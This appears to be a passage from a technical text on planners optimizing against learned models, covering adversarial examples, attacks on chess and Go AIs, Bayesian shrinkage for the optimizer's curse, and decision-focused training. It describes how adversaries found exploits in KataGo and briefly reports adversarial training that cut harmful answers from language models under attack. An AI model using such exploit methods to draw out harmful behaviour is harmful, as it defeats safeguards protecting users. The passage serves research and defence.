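A planner that stays close to familiar actions, as Dream-MPC does, avoids large errors only if there are none near those actions. Research on adversarial examples measures how close such errors are to familiar inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Most of this research concerns image classifiers. A classifier may label nearly every test image correctly, yet a search can find a small change to almost any of those images that makes the classifier label it wrongly.

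### An attacker and a planner

An attacker and a planner both search against a model that is accurate on average. The attacker looks for a large error X, while the planner looks for a high score U = V + X, where V is the true value. The planner finds errors only because they raise the score. If the model is smooth, the gradient of U is the gradient of V plus the gradient of X, so the planner behaves like an attacker wherever the error changes more steeply than the true value. Unlike an attacker, it does not seek out underestimates.

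A chess experiment shows how much the aim of the search matters. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained small language models on lists of moves, from which the models had to learn the rules. An adversary then played only legal moves as White against each model, and succeeded if the model ever replied with an illegal one. The table gives the results for a model trained on 10 million random games.

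| How White chose among its legal moves | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The move the model rated most likely | 17% |
| The move the model rated least likely | 52% |
| At random | 67% |
| The move that made an illegal reply most likely | 97% |

Random moves resemble the training data most closely. They succeeded in 67% of games, partly because a game has many moves and one error is enough. If a game had 75 replies, an error rate of 1.5% per reply would produce that success rate. Searching for errors raised the success rate to 97%. None of the 24 models that Balogh and Jelasity trained always played legally.

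### From average error to nearby error

A geometric argument links a model's error rate to the distance of its nearest errors. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies it to noisy images. Each noisy input is made by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n numbers in an original input. The error set contains every input the model gets wrong. For a planner, it could contain every action the model overrates by more than 10 points. If 1% of the noisy inputs fall in the error set, at least half of all the noisy inputs lie within 2.33σ of it.

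To see why, suppose the error set is everything beyond a flat boundary. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it is normal with standard deviation σ. For 1% of the noisy inputs to fall beyond the boundary, it must be 2.33σ from the original input. Half of the noisy inputs have moved toward the boundary, so they are closer than that. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that no other shape keeps its distance better. For any error set that contains a share μ of the noisy inputs, with μ below one half,

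median distance to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

This distance is small compared with the length of the noise itself, which is about σ√n, or 100σ when n is 10,000. A random change of that length causes an error one time in 100, but for half of the noisy inputs, a further change of 2.33σ in the right direction is enough to cause one. Greater accuracy moves the errors away only slowly. At an error rate of one in a million, half of the noisy inputs are still within 4.75σ of an error.

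Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, prove a similar result without noise, for points spread evenly over a sphere. At a fixed error rate, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the number of dimensions, n, grows. They also trained a network to tell two concentric spheres apart in 500 dimensions. It classified 20 million random test points without a mistake, but a gradient search restricted to the inner sphere, of radius 1, still found errors. These were an average of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

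The researchers also trained a simpler network whose errors they could read directly from its 500 coefficients. After training on a million examples, it too made no mistakes on 20 million test points, although more than half of its coefficients were wrong, because the effects of the wrong coefficients cancelled out on typical points. When the researchers started from perfect coefficients and trained further, the average loss fell but errors appeared. Training from an ordinary starting point on unlimited fresh data did produce a perfect network.

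### What the argument assumes

The limit uses the error rate on noisy inputs, which can be much higher than the rate on clean ones, and it assumes that the noise does not change the right answer. It also applies to the distance from a noisy input. For the distance from the original input, the formula is exact only if the boundary is flat.

Ford and colleagues found that real image classifiers come close to the flat case. For one picture, noise with a length of about 31 produced a particular wrong label 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts an error with that label at a distance of 0.25, and a search found one at 0.19. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024. They also report an exception, a classifier of handwritten digits that, after special training, resisted small changes but did no better in noise.

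The formula also assumes equal noise in every direction. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extends it to unequal noise. For ordinary distance, σ becomes the standard deviation in the most variable direction. Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, so errors could be much farther away than the equal-noise formula suggests. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set that contains 1% of the images but lies 6.59 away on average. The errors of a real network, which misclassified 0.7% of images, were only 1.3 away. Prescott and colleagues estimate that, on a standard set of small photographs, it is geometrically possible for an imperfect classifier to withstand small changes to over 93% of images. They conclude that geometry is not the main reason current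 classifiers fail.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on the same images at different resolutions. As the number of pixels grew, each class of images occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the space. This violates an assumption behind several proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) had shown that some shrinkage of this kind is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, though it does not guarantee one.

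Attacks still became easier at higher resolution. For one classifier of vegetable seeds, the mean-squared change per pixel needed to fool 90% of images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. The total length of the change doubled, from about 0.15 to 0.29, but it shrank relative to the image, because the length of an image with the same pixel values grows about sixfold.

Another explanation, argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), is that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on images whose labels matched only the small changes made by an attack. The classifier was still accurate on ordinary test images.

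A tester can use the formula to estimate how far a planner's recorded plans are from large errors. The tester adds noise to the plans, carries them out, and counts how often the model badly overrates the result. If the model badly overrates 1% of them, errors of that size are probably within a few σ. If it badly overrates none, the formula puts no limit on the distance. A failed attack doesn't rule out nearby errors either, since a better search might find some.

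### Optimizing a design against a fitted score

Offline model-based optimization applies an attacker's method to design problems. A team has a fixed set of designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, with a measured score for each, and cannot test new ones during the search. It fits a model that predicts the score, then improves a recorded design's predicted score by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the design in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. An attacker uses the same procedure on an image classifier to raise its loss.

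A calculated example shows how an accurate model can fail here. Suppose a design consists of 1,000 numbers. Across the recorded designs, ten of the numbers have a standard deviation of 1, and the other 990 have a standard deviation of only 0.01 because engineers rarely changed them. The true score is the first number minus half the sum of the 990 numbers' squared deviations from their usual values.

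The team fits a linear model that gets the weights of the ten variable numbers right, but each of the other 990 weights is wrong by 0.3, some too high and some too low. Least squares would typically produce errors of about this size with 110,000 records whose scores contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. On the recorded designs, the mean-squared error is only about 990 × 0.3² × 0.01² = 0.009, so the model explains 99% of the variance in the true scores.

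However, the errors add up in the gradient. The gradient's length is √(1 + 990 × 0.3²), or about 9.5, while its component along the first number is only 1, so the search mostly changes the 990 numbers. The table gives the average results from a typical recorded design.

| Distance moved | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 9.5 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 28.5 | −4.1 |

Moving a distance of 1 changes each of the 990 numbers by only about 0.03, or three times its usual standard deviation. The predicted score rises steadily throughout, so, as on Wall, we can't tell from it where the true score begins to fall.

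A search that changed only the ten variable numbers would follow the true gradient, and all of its predicted gain would be real. The search can go wrong in directions where the data vary too little to determine the weights but where it can still move. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found related directions in image data, along which the images vary little. These directions help an ordinary classifier but not a robust one.

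### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go programs let us test whether very strong typical play rules out failures that a search can find. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, chooses moves with a tree search that combines the exact rules with a neural network's evaluation of each position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, to beat KataGo.

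The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It could run KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to the network's weights or gradients. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then blocked early passing and trained a second adversary, which found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary won every game against the patched program without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes KataGo stronger than the best humans. Against the unpatched program with 10 million steps per move, the adversary still won 72%. Training the adversary took less than 14% of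 the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary loses to amateurs and beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness. Human experts have learned to use the same method.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. One of their defences alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds each. The other used a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

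| Defence | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against known attacks. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries when it used enough search. But the separately trained adversary in the table needed less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on rings that a human player would easily handle, so the programs had learned to avoid particular positions without learning the general rule.

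More search made KataGo harder to beat, because its search uses the exact rules and can continue beyond some of the positions the network misjudges. A planner whose predictions also come from a learned model lacks this safeguard.

### What adversarial training has achieved

Adversarial training means training a model on the inputs that an attack finds. In image classification, it usually forces attackers to make larger changes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that it raised the mean-squared change needed to fool the seed classifier on 90% of images by a factor of 2.6 to 4.6, depending on resolution. The attack still succeeded with changes far too small to alter what the picture shows.

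Adversarial training has also made language models harder to misuse. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a model and an attacker against each other. Four kinds of attack drew harmful answers from the original Qwen model in 45% to 62% of attempts, and from the trained model in 7% to 25%. The evidence for world models is more limited. In a small experiment in Parmar's *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (2026), adversarial training reduced the effect of a disturbed input on later predictions by about 60%.

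These gains come without guarantees, and Prach and Lampert wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to train highly accurate image classifiers guaranteed to withstand small changes to an image. They describe a problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data. In their experiments on real images, the amount of training data was the main factor in robustness.

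### Where a planner differs from an attacker

A planner is less likely than an attacker to reach a nearby error, for several reasons. One is that a robot's plans often consist of few numbers. A 15-step plan for a single motor has only 15 numbers, so random noise has a length of about 3.9σ, not much more than the 2.33σ to the nearest error in the earlier example. With 38 numbers per step, the noise has a length of about 24σ, which is again much greater than the distance to the nearest error.

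Many planners search without gradients. In 10,000 dimensions, a random step typically covers about 1% of its length in any particular direction, and estimating the gradient by changing one number at a time takes about 10,000 evaluations. Errors are therefore harder to find without gradients, but the Go adversary found them that way.

A planner that compares only a few options is also unlikely to come across a rare error. Restricting it to feasible actions can help if the restriction removes the directions in which the model is wrong. The rules of chess and Go did not remove them, since every attack used legal moves.

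An attacker on an image classifier keeps the changes small so that nobody notices them, but a planner has no such limit unless its developers set one. It can therefore also reach errors far from any recorded action, as Bakshi and Bose's robot arm did.

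## Correcting the estimates by Bayesian shrinkage

Even a planner that stays close to familiar actions has to choose between noisy scores, and the plan with the highest score still tends to be worth less than predicted. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each score toward a typical value before choosing, and shrinking noisier scores more.

### The procedure

1. Set a prior, which describes how the true values vary before anyone looks at the scores. The simplest is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ.
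2. Estimate the variance s² of the noise in each option's score.
3. Replace each score U by m + b(U − m), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²).
4. Choose the option with the highest corrected score.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The prior makes V less likely the further it is from m, and the score makes V less likely the further it is from U. For normal distributions, the most likely V is where the two pulls balance:

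(V − m)/τ² = (U − V)/s².

Solving for V gives the corrected score, which is also the average true value of plans with the same original score. The remaining variance of V is bs². Suppose plans are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 10, a score of 80 is corrected to 65. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, the same score is corrected to 56.

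### Why selection needs no further correction

If the prior and the noise model are right, each option's corrected score is the average of its true value, V(a), given all the scores. The search uses only the scores, so they determine which option it chooses, and the average true value of the chosen option, given the scores, is also its corrected score. This holds for every possible set of scores, so the expected overestimate is zero, whatever rule the search uses. Choosing the option with the highest corrected score also gives the highest expected true value.

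Raw scores are unbiased in the sense that they are right on average for a given true value, whereas corrected scores are right on average for a given set of scores. Smith and Winkler, in a passage quoted under Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), point out that the decision maker knows the scores but not the true values, so only the second property helps.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for experiments that a company selects because their estimates pass a threshold. Selection divides both the joint density of V and U and the density of U by the probability of passing, so this factor cancels when we divide the first density by the second to get the distribution of V given U. In a simulation of 10,000 experiments, the raw estimates that passed a significance test were too high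 on average, but the corrected ones were not.

The proof holds only if the correction uses all the data that influenced the selection. If a team tests one product change many times and keeps only the tests that pass, the discarded tests also contain evidence about the change's true value, so the team needs a further adjustment. The same applies to someone who scores one plan with many random seeds and reports only the best runs.

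### When shrinkage changes the choice

If every score has the same noise, the shrinkage factor b is the same for all options, so the ranking doesn't change. The correction then improves only the forecast of the chosen option's value.

Shrinkage can change the ranking of options when some scores are noisier than others. If the prior mean m is 0 and the prior standard deviation τ is 1, a score of 5 with a noise standard deviation of 3 shrinks to 0.5, while a score of 3 with a noise standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.5.

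The gain can be large. Suppose a search compares 1,000 plans from this prior, and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1 for 900 of them and 3 for the other 100. The plan with the highest raw score is nearly always one of the noisier 100. Its score averages about 7.9, but its true value averages only about 0.8. The plan with the highest corrected score has an average true value of about 2.3.

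### A wrong prior

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the guarantee fails if the assumed prior differs from the actual distribution of true values. How much this matters depends on the size and direction of the difference.

Suppose a search compares 100 options whose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and every score has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest raw score averages 2.80. The correct shrinkage factor b is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, so the winner's true value averages 0.56. An analyst who assumes that τ, the standard deviation of the true values, is 1 uses b = 0.5 and reports 1.40 on average, which removes just over 60% of the raw score's overestimate.

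| Assumed τ | b | Winner's corrected score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.24 | 1.68 |
| No correction | 1 | 2.80 | 2.24 |

The true value is 0.56 in every row, because the noise is equal and the choice never changes. In general, if the analyst uses b′ instead of the correct b, the average error is (b′ − b) times the winner's lead over m, compared with (1 − b) times the lead for the raw score. When the noise is at least as large as the true spread, b is at most one half, so no wrong value of τ can make the average error larger than without a correction, as long as m is right.

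An error in the prior mean adds (1 − b) times that error to each corrected score. If the mean is too high by 1, an option with b = 0.5 gains 0.5, but a noisier option with b = 0.1 gains 0.9. A prior mean that is too high therefore favours the options the analyst knows least about.

### Estimating the prior from the scores

Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the scores. The average score estimates m. The variance of the scores is τ² + s² on average, so subtracting s² gives an estimate of τ².

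A comment on Muehlhauser's post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50, and that label is exact. Each of the other nine labels is the true count plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. These labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, with a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves 5 for τ². So b = 5/71.5 = 0.07, and the estimate for the box labelled 60 shrinks to 49.4. The box with exactly 50 coins is therefore the better choice, and the other nine boxes did in fact hold only 45 coins each.

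However, nine boxes are too few to estimate τ² well. With N options and equal noise, the standard error of the estimate is about (τ² + s²)√(2/(N − 1)), which is 36 here. If the estimate had been one standard error higher, at 41, the label of 60 would have shrunk to 52.9 and the analyst would have picked the wrong box. Even with the 100 options in the earlier case, the standard error is 0.18, compared with a true τ² of 0.25.

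Hierarchical Bayes deals with this uncertainty by putting a further prior on m and τ and averaging over their plausible values. This helps most when there are few options, but the result then depends more on the further prior. Some estimators handle unequal noise badly and shrink the noisiest estimates least. Morris (2012) describes this "reversed shrinkage defect" and shows that suitable hierarchical models avoid it.

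Companies have used these methods in online experiments for some years. In *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019) developed empirical Bayes estimators for tests with many variants and found that they had lower mean-squared error than separate averages for each variant.

In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) report using AI agents to search for better instructions for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the team works. In each of eight cycles, the company tested one to three new versions on users for about 48 hours. It then adopted the version that most increased the share of users who came back the next day, unless that version failed a safety check or none beat the current one. Together, the measured gains came to 29.4%.

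To correct this figure, the team fitted a prior to all 19 versions tested. The mean gain was 1.02%, τ was 1.88%, and the noise had an average standard deviation of 3.05%. The table shows three of the seven adopted versions.

| Cycle | Measured gain | Noise s | b | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.91% | 5.00% | 0.12 | 1.63% |
| 5 | 5.12% | 2.43% | 0.37 | 2.56% |
| 8 | 6.53% | 3.07% | 0.27 | 2.53% |

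Cycle 8 had the largest measured gain, but cycle 5 has a slightly larger gain after the correction because its test was less noisy. The corrected total gain is 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Simulating the selection process gave a similar total of 11.1%. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but Zhu and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because the app was also changing in other ways.

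The interval treats the fitted prior as exact. By the formula above, the estimate of 3.5 for τ² has a standard error of roughly 4, so the data barely distinguish τ from zero. If τ were zero and the mean stayed the same, each adopted version would yield a gain of about 1%, and the total gain would be about 7%.

### Hybrid shrinkage

A normal prior with a single τ moves all equally noisy scores the same fraction of the way toward m. This shrinks the scores of the best options too much if the true values are heavy-tailed, with a few options far better than the rest. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) proposed a hybrid method for this problem at Meta, and the 2026 paper with the same title develops it further.

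The method gives each option its own prior variance, which grows with the option's score. With m = 0, the version for everyday use sets this variance to (U² + τ²)/4, so the amount it subtracts from a score is

4s²U/(U² + τ² + 4s²).

For large scores, this amount shrinks toward zero. The table compares the two methods for s = τ = 1.

| Raw score | Single prior | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
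| 2 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.62 |

Mudd and colleagues simulated three kinds of mistake. In one, the true effects had a positive mean but the prior assumed zero. As the mean rose, the single prior shrank the estimates too much, and the hybrid did better. In another, the true effects followed a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution. The hybrid always improved on the uncorrected estimates, but the single prior made them worse when the tails were heaviest.

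The third mistake was hidden selection. An experiment had to pass on two measures, but the correction used only one. When the effects on the two measures were strongly correlated, the single prior shrank the estimates too much because it left out the evidence from the other measure. The hybrid had less bias in this case but a larger mean-squared error. A planner would make the same mistake if it filtered plans with a safety score and then left that score out of the correction.

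The team also analyzed 167 real experiments that Meta had run and then repeated, each on a new sample. The table compares each method's estimates with the repeat results. Errors are multiplied by 1,000, and the last column gives the share of 90% intervals that contained the value they were checked against.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.280 | 92% |
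| Single prior | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid | 1.012 | 91% |

The single prior reduced the error by 12% and the hybrid by 21%. But the uncorrected intervals already had the right coverage, which they would not have had under strong selection. These results are therefore better evidence that shrinkage improves accuracy than that it corrects severe overestimation.

The hybrid also has a drawback when the simple prior is right. In the earlier case with 100 options, it estimates the winner's value at about 1.9 when the true value is 0.56, even if the analyst knows that τ is 0.5.

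A more serious problem for world models is that the hybrid barely shrinks extreme scores. That is reasonable in an experiment that averages over many users, because the noise in an average is close to normal. But a world model's errors may have a heavier tail than the true values, and the score alone does not show whether an option is exceptional or the model is badly wrong about it. Suppose the true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an error above x is x⁻². An option with a score of 100 is then worth about 0.03 on average. With s = τ = 1, the single prior would give an estimate of 50, and the hybrid would give almost exactly 100.

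### Matching the correction to the aim

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, show that the best correction depends on what the decision maker wants to know. Let b* be the truly best option. Then

U(a*) − V(a*) = [U(a*) − V(b*)] + [V(b*) − V(a*)].

The left-hand side is the error in forecasting the chosen option's value. The first bracket is the error in using that option's score to estimate the value of the best option, and the last bracket is the loss. A correction that makes one of these two estimates unbiased leaves the other biased by the average loss.

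They simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants, 20,000 times for each setting. The table gives the method they recommend for reducing average error, except in the last column, which gives the method they recommend for minimizing loss. The difference between the options is measured in standard deviations of a single participant's outcome.

| True difference | Forecasting the chosen option | Estimating the best option's value | Choosing well |
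|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Any method |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

Cross-fitting does sample splitting twice, swapping the roles of the two halves of the data, and averages the two estimates. The bootstrap resamples the data many times to estimate how much selection inflates the top score.

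Choosing with only half the data makes it more likely that the worse option is picked. For a difference of 0.5 and 50 participants per option, the chance rises from 0.6% to 3.9%. Someone who wants both a good choice and a good forecast should therefore choose with all the data and correct the forecast separately. Corrections can make estimates more variable, so a company may no longer be able to tell whether the winner beats its existing product.

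In this test, shrinkage had to estimate the prior's spread from only two options. Berman and colleagues then simulated tests modelled on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, with two to ten options, 82% of which had no effect. Shrinkage had the lowest mean-squared error when there were few options, but bootstrap corrections overtook it as the number grew. Making no correction always gave the lowest loss.

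### Does Bayes cure the curse?

Smith and Winkler call their method "disciplined skepticism", and Muehlhauser calls the solution "rather straightforward".

Gelman, who wrote the 2026 blog post on decision trees, independently reached a similar answer in 2007. He and two co-authors proposed hierarchical Bayes and a form of the bootstrap for the same problem and compared them in simulations.

The main objection concerns the source of the prior. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post did not know which prior to use. Another argued that the corrected estimates still rest on earlier judgements about values and uncertainty, so the method might only hide old mistakes. Christian Smith develops this objection for charities deciding what to fund in *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly,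 and that not all uncertainty should be expressed as precise probabilities. The title's "wrong-way reduction" is the replacement of a messy problem with a neat one that is no easier to solve. One reply beneath the post argued that how people use an estimate in a decision often matters more than whether they use numbers at all.

The wrong-prior example partly answers the objection, since a rough prior can remove much of the overestimate. But the example assumes the analyst knows how noisy the estimates are. A team can measure the noise with repeated simulations or user tests, while a charity with a single speculative estimate has little data for measuring it.

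Mudd and colleagues trace the view that a Bayesian need not adjust for selection to Dawid's 1994 paper on selection paradoxes. Later work by Yekutieli and by Woody and colleagues found that the view holds only under certain assumptions about how selection works. Those assumptions fail when a team tests one change repeatedly and keeps the successes. Even when they hold, a bad prior can leave the top score too high. If τ is very large, b is close to 1, and the analyst reports the top score almost unchanged, even if all 100 options are equally good and the score is 2.5 standard deviations too high. The error comes from the prior, because using a very large τ amounts to assuming that the options differ by far more than the noise. If that were true, the top score would be nearly right.

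People who distrust any prior can correct for selection directly. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) derives estimates and confidence intervals that remain valid given which option won. But Berman and colleagues explain that the intervals can become infinitely long when the top options are nearly tied. A hybrid version prevents this, but it gave wider intervals than necessary in their simulations.

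### Errors that shrinkage leaves in place

All these methods treat the error as noise that has a known size and is independent across options. A world model's systematic errors do not fit this description.

If a model overrates every option by the same amount, the mean score is too high by that amount, and empirical Bayes removes none of the bias because it shrinks the scores toward that mean. If the model overrates only one family of similar options, that family appears to be better. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores does not remove the variance caused by the bias, so the estimate of τ² is too large, and so is b. For a deterministic network, the measured noise is zero, so b is 1 and shrinkage changes nothing.

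An analyst could instead use the mean-squared error on a held-out test as s², but this may barely help. For the straight line fitted to a peak, that error was 0.0033, while the true outcomes have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.083. This gives b = 0.96, so the prediction at the chosen action falls only from 0.995 to 0.976, although the true outcome there is 0.

A full Bayesian analysis of the line's slope does no better, because the model is misspecified. Each record multiplies the posterior odds between two slopes by their likelihood ratio for that record. With n records from the test distribution D, the log odds therefore grow in proportion to n, in favour of the slope that fits D better. The prior's contribution stays fixed, so enough data outweighs it.

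If the analyst treats the line's errors as normal noise, the posterior for the slope after 10,000 records is centred on about 0.995, with a standard deviation of 0.001, which falls to 0.0001 after a million records. More data therefore makes the analyst more certain of a slope that predicts 0.995 where the truth is 0. Averaging over the posterior doesn't help, because every slope with appreciable probability gives almost the same wrong prediction. A prior that included peaked curves would solve the problem, but the analyst would have to think of including them.

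## Training the model to be accurate where the search will look

Developers can change a model's training objective, the quantity that training minimizes, instead of correcting the model's scores afterwards. An ordinary objective counts errors of the same size equally, whether or not they affect a decision, so a model with limited capacity may use most of it on irrelevant details. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this mismatch between training a model to predict well and using it to earn reward.

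### When better prediction does not bring better control

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They compared each model's one-step prediction accuracy with the reward a planner got by using it. Planners tended to get more reward with models that were more accurate on expert runs. There was no clear trend when the test data covered the whole range of states and actions. Expert runs stay near the states that a good plan visits, so accuracy on them is probably closer to accuracy under the selected distribution Q.

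They also altered a cart-pole model to lower the reward obtained with it without reducing its accuracy. They adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the model's parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy on validation data rose slightly.

Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020), in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, found more support for ordinary accuracy. They trained five model designs on the same recordings of seven control tasks, with camera images as input. On five tasks, the designs that predicted reward more accurately also tended to score higher, with correlations between error and score from −0.47 to −0.98. The clearest exception was balancing a pole, where a design that scored 979 had a larger reward error than one that scored 415.

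One of the five designs predicted only rewards. On five tasks it scored less than half as much as the best design that also predicted images, and on the other two every design scored above 900. Training a model to predict only what the planner needs can therefore make it worse at the task. The ranking of the designs also changed when each model had to collect its own data, because exploring well and predicting well are different abilities.

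### Weighting the training data

A simple remedy is to weight the error on each training record by Q(a)/D(a), which would make the average training error equal the average error under Q. But nobody knows Q until the search has used the model, and Q changes when the model does. Weighting also doesn't help where D contains no records.

Lambert and colleagues weighted each training record by e^(−d), where d is its distance from the nearest point of an expert's run. This improved control when training data were scarce. Models trained only on points very close to the expert's run did worse, because the planner strayed from that run into states the models had not learned. They concede that the method is also impractical when nobody knows the best run in advance.

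### A less accurate model that chooses better

Decision-focused learning trains a model to minimize the loss from the decisions its predictions lead to, instead of the prediction error. Suppose a driver chooses between two routes. Route A always takes 10 minutes. Route B's time depends on the traffic level x, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model must predict that time as a straight-line function of x.

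| Traffic x | Route A, minutes | Route B, minutes | Line 3 + 9x | Line 1 + 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 17 |

The line 3 + 9x is the least-squares fit, with a mean-squared error of 8. It predicts 12 minutes for route B in medium traffic, so the driver takes route A and loses 2 minutes. The line 1 + 8x has a mean-squared error of 17.7, but it ranks the routes correctly at every traffic level.

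Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) give a similar example with 20 data points in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. The least-squares lines for two roads follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place. Another pair of lines is far from the data but crosses in the right place, so using it to choose a road leads to no wrong choices.

### The SPO+ loss

In their general setting, a decision is a list of numbers w, such as which roads to drive, and its true cost is c·w, the sum of each number times its cost. The model predicts the costs as ĉ. Let w*(ĉ) be the decision that is cheapest according to the prediction. The SPO loss is

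SPO(ĉ, c) = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).

This is the loss as defined earlier, written for costs. It is hard to train on because it stays constant while the prediction changes a little, and then jumps when the decision switches. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derive a smoother upper limit:

1. Subtract 2ĉ·w*(ĉ) from the first term and add it back, which changes nothing. The loss becomes (c − 2ĉ)·w*(ĉ) + 2ĉ·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).
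2. Replace (c − 2ĉ)·w*(ĉ) with the maximum of (c − 2ĉ)·w over all allowed decisions w. This cannot lower the total.
3. Replace 2ĉ·w*(ĉ) with 2ĉ·w*(c). This cannot lower the total either, because w*(ĉ) is the cheapest decision under ĉ.

The result is the SPO+ loss:

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c).

The SPO+ loss is convex in the predicted costs ĉ, so training a linear model on it cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. For each training record, the computer finds the best decision for the costs 2ĉ − c, where c is the true costs, and compares it with the best decision for c. The difference between the two decisions gives the direction in which to adjust the prediction.

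With two options, let g be the true cost of the worse option minus that of the better one, and let ĝ be the predicted difference, which is negative if the model ranks them wrongly. Then SPO+ = max(g − 2ĝ, 0), so the penalty is zero when ĝ is at least half of g. For the least-squares line in medium traffic, g is 2 and ĝ is −2, so the penalty is 6. The line 1 + 8x has no penalty at any traffic level.

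In tests on shortest-path problems, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that the advantage of SPO+ over ordinary training generally grew as the model became more misspecified. When the true relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained with SPO+ beat a random forest, which is a far more flexible method.

Their main theorem covers a different case, in which the model can represent any function, the costs have a continuous and symmetric distribution, and the best decision is unique. Minimizing the expected SPO+ loss then gives the true average costs. Least squares does too, so the theorem is no reason to prefer SPO+. With skewed costs, SPO+ can fail. In one counterexample, two optional purchases cost 2 each on average, so the best decision is to buy neither. SPO+ leads to a predicted cost of zero for both, which makes every decision look equally good.

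Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, adds bounds showing that a model with nearly minimal SPO+ loss also has nearly minimal SPO loss. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses SPO+ as a substitute because the SPO loss remains difficult to minimize.

### Value-aware learning for longer plans

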